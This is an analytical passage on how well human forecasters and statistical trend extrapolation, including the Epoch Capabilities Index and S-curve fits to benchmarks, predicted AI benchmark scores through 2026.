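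In January, the Slay the Spire task required results comparable to a top player's. By August, the criterion had changed to a top player with 50 hours of practice, a lower standard that AI still had not met.

AI was furthest ahead of Cotra's forecasts in mathematics. Several AI systems got full marks at the July olympiad, while her forecast required only a solution to the hardest problem. She had also expected AI to score about 80% on FrontierMath's original three tiers by December, and Fable 5 passed that score on the corrected version in June. It is less clear whether AI has met the journal-paper criterion, because several people told her that AI agents could find proofs but could not explain them well enough to write the paper alone. In late November, *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.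 Even that proof would not settle her forecast, which requires the AI to write the paper from scratch.

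## Human forecasts compared with trend extrapolation

Human forecasters have easily beaten a forecast of no change on AI benchmarks, but have done only about as well as a fitted trend. A statistical forecast from February 2025 had much the same errors for the end of that year as the AI 2025 survey. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been easier to extrapolate than individual benchmarks. A straight-line extrapolation from November 2025 came within about a point of the highest ECI score in September 2026.

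### Two simple rules in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants in the institute's 2022 tournament with two simple rules. One predicts that a quantity will stay the same, and the other predicts that its current trend will continue. Individual participants did not beat either rule over the 38 resolved questions. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

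The choice of questions explains part of this. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. For example, if no country uses a nuclear weapon within two years, a forecast of "no change" gets a perfect score, and a careful forecaster who gave a 1% chance of use scores slightly worse.

Only some of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks, where predicting "no change" works very poorly. The best MATH score rose from 50.3% in June 2022 to about 88% two years later, so a "no change" forecast would have missed by almost 38 points, while Metaculus users missed by 5. On the four tests in the AI 2025 survey that are scored in percentages, "no change" would have missed by 30 points on average, and the median respondent missed by 10.

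When a score rises, a forecast of a rise beats a forecast of "no change" if its gain ratio is above 0.5, because the forecast rise is then less than twice the actual rise. Even the 2021 forecast for MATH, with a ratio of 7.5, beat "no change". Some overestimates did worse than "no change". *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench Verified had a ratio of 0.19, and the first Metaculus median for Humanity's Last Exam had a ratio of 0.40.

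Trend extrapolation is a stronger baseline, but a straight line soon fails on a test with a maximum score of 100%. Jacob Steinhardt's straight-line fit to the MATH scores in July 2022 reached 85% in June 2023 and would have reached 120% a year later. His own forecast for 2023 was 12 points below the line and much closer to the result. A curve that flattens as scores approach 100% would be a fairer comparison for human forecasts.

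### From a release date to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six statistical methods. Two go directly from an input, either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it, to a benchmark score. The other four first convert the input into a measure of general capability. The researchers tried two such measures:

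- Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. A model gains rating points by winning these comparisons.
- PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. It is the single number that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models.

The method they chose for their forecasts starts from the release date and goes through Elo. It has three steps:

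1. Take the models that had the highest rating when they came out, and fit a straight line to their ratings over time.
2. Take every model that has both a rating and a score on the benchmark, and fit an S-curve that converts one into the other.
3. Read the expected rating for a future date off the line, and put it into the S-curve.

If $t$ is the date, $R$ the rating and $s$ the score, the two fitted equations are

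$$R = a + bt \qquad\text{and}\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+kR)}}$$

The second equation keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%. Using separate equations also makes better use of scarce data. Only a few models have ever held the record on a given benchmark, but weaker models also help show how ratings relate to scores.

To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for the leading models on six older benchmarks.

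| Capability measure | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

PC-1 did slightly better than Elo, but it requires scores on several benchmarks for every model, whereas nearly all the leading public models have an Elo rating. Release dates are also public, while most companies no longer disclose how much computing power they use. The test provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, because some of the periods it covered were only two months long.

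### The statistical forecasts beside the survey's

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for most benchmarks, because a score depends so much on the software around the model. With their own simple setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Their low forecast assumes the simple setup, and their high forecast also uses results from public leaderboards. For January 2026 the two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% and 87%. (One passage in the paper gives 55% and 85%.)

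The survey asked for the best score by any eligible system, so the high forecast is the appropriate comparison. RE-Bench had only a low forecast.

| Question | Statistical forecast | Human median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, around New Year 2026 | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, around New Year 2026 | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, around New Year 2026 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified passes 90% | March 2026 | September 2025 | April 2026 |

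On the first two tests, the survey respondents and the formula were almost equally wrong, and in the same directions. One of the respondents' mistakes was expecting companies to hide their scores, but that can't explain why the formula was also too low on Cybench. More likely, both forecasts were too low because the scores published by the end of 2024 were low. Pimpale and colleagues suspected this, because they found little difference between simple and elaborate setups on Cybench and attributed it to how little effort anyone had made on that test.

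On SWE-bench Verified, neither the formula nor the respondents accounted for problems with unfair tests. The researchers set the top of the S-curve at 100%, which assumes that every problem has a fair test.

The survey's respondents forecast RE-Bench far more accurately than the formula did, but the comparison was uneven. The formula used METR's scores for eight models, and METR had not tried hard to maximize the models' performance. Respondents were forecasting the best result from any permitted method, including many attempts at each problem.

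The formula's best forecast was that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would pass 90% in March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview passed that mark on 7 April, while 13 Metaculus users had expected this to happen more than six months earlier. However, the formula's 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Scores also stayed near 81% through the winter, below the predicted curve, and then rose 13 points with Mythos Preview.

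On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's simple trend line was also more accurate than any group on the institute's panel, though the panel was forecasting when AI would *beat* the superforecasters, which is somewhat harder than matching them.

All of these forecasts required judgement, because someone had to choose the data, the curve and its ceiling. The choice between simple and elaborate setups alone changed the SWE-bench forecast by 33 points, while the human median and the high statistical forecast differed by one point.

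### Extrapolating the Epoch Capabilities Index

As Epoch AI (2026) explains, it introduced the ECI in October 2025 because single benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare the leading models for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The model's score on the benchmark is then

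$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve of score against capability is steeper when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from solving a few of them to solving most.

The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on. The fit uses no dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily. Even so, the best models' capability has risen in roughly a straight line for long periods.

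In November 2025 the highest ECI was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the pace in December at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. GPT-6 Astra came out about 0.79 years after Gemini 3 Pro, so the trend predicts

$$154 + 15.5\times 0.79\approx 166$$

and Epoch AI measured 167. The ends of the interval give 164 and 168. A one-point error is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements themselves. Epoch AI gives o3, for example, a value of 147.1 and a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5.

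Ajeya Cotra's forecast on Planned Obsolescence was close to an extrapolation. In January 2026 she cited the same starting value and pace, and forecast 169 for the end of the year. Extending the trend from the day she wrote also gives 169, while extending it from Gemini 3 Pro's release gives about 171. Astra scored 167 in September, and four more months at the old pace would add five points, so her forecast looks slightly low.

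Epoch AI estimates all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change older models' values. The fairest way to judge Cotra's forecast would be to take Gemini 3 Pro's value and the year-end record from the same edition and check whether they differ by more or less than 15 points.

### Why one test leaps while the index stays on trend

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra, the ECI rose 13 points, about as expected. Over the same period, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 19% to 97.6%. Epoch AI's corrections to the test account for some of that rise, but scores on an unchanged test can also rise sharply when the leading models reach the steep part of its S-curve.

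FrontierMath's original three tiers make a convenient example. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on them with an ECI of 154, and Cotra reckoned that an ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85%. A curve through those two points has a steepness of

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}-\ln\frac{0.38}{0.62}}{169-154}\approx 0.148$$

and crosses 50% at an ECI of about 157. Now suppose a forecaster's ECI forecast is 4 points too low, which is about three months of progress. The effect on her benchmark forecast depends on where the models are on the curve.

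| ECI forecast | Actual ECI | Score forecast | Actual score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 144 | 7% | 12% | 5 |
| 155 | 159 | 42% | 56% | 15 |
| 172 | 176 | 90% | 94% | 4 |

The same error in forecasting AI capability throws off a predicted benchmark score by three times as many points in the middle of the score range as near either end. On a benchmark where scores rise twice as steeply with capability, the error in the middle would be up to 29 points. Errors in timing have the same effect. If a company releases a model three months earlier than expected, the record ECI score will also be about 4 points above the forecast.

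Misses look smaller when expressed as time. The Cybench forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.1 during the year and the forecast fell short by 1.0, so respondents were roughly half a year behind.

The shape of the curve by itself makes errors larger in both directions, but it explains why a forecast is too low when people extend recent gains in a straight line. For example, if a score rose from 5% to 10% in a year, three more years of 5-point gains would bring it to 25%, while three more years of the same progress in log-odds would bring it to 51%. Near the top of the curve, a straight-line forecast is too high instead.

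In several of the results, forecasts were too low when the best score was low and too high when it was already high. They were too low for MATH when the best score was 7%, for OSWorld at 24.5% and for FrontierMath at 2%, and too high for SWE-bench Verified at 72%. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, because forecasts were too high even though the best score was still below 20%.

In the 2021 MATH forecast, forecasters misjudged both how fast models would improve and how that improvement would affect the score. Even when measured in log-odds, which remove the effect of the S-shaped curve relating ability to score, the score rose 3.9 times as far as they expected.

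### Where extrapolation fails

Extrapolation assumes a constant pace, but progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the ECI of the best models rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with companies' turn to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Extrapolating the old pace from that April to the end of 2025 would have given a forecast about 12 points too low. On the FrontierMath curve above, a 12-point difference in ECI can mean a score of 71% instead of 29%.

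Forecasts made later had smaller errors. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the data available in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and their forecasts for the following year were only slightly too low.

Knowing when to abandon an old trend is also hard. Ho and colleagues built a method for detecting sudden accelerations and tested it on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. On the real data, the estimated increase in pace in 2024 was a factor of 1.95, just below the researchers' threshold of 2. People can react to a single announcement long before a statistical test can detect a change, but they can also overreact, as the FrontierMath forecasters did after o3.

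A single index also hides differences in which tasks each model does well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability would suggest, and worse on a test of recognising places from pictures. Even a correct forecast of the index could therefore give the wrong score on a particular test, depending on which company's model holds the record.

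Trends are hardest to extrapolate on new benchmarks, which have few past scores. Six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, a forecaster had only two values for the best score, 2% and 24%, from different testers. Another increase of the same size in log-odds would have brought the score to 83% by early February 2025. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Epoch AI's reviewer says he had thought 75% a reasonable forecast, partly because of simulations based on the limited data then available.

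Using the ECI for the pace of progress solves only part of this problem, because the forecaster still needs the new test's difficulty and steepness. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 142 and scores 2%. Steepness values of 0.15 and 0.30 can both fit that result if the difficulty is set to match. But after 12 more ECI points, the first curve gives a score of 11% and the second gives 43%. The forecaster can't tell from scores near zero which curve is right. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts based on it too low for those benchmarks.
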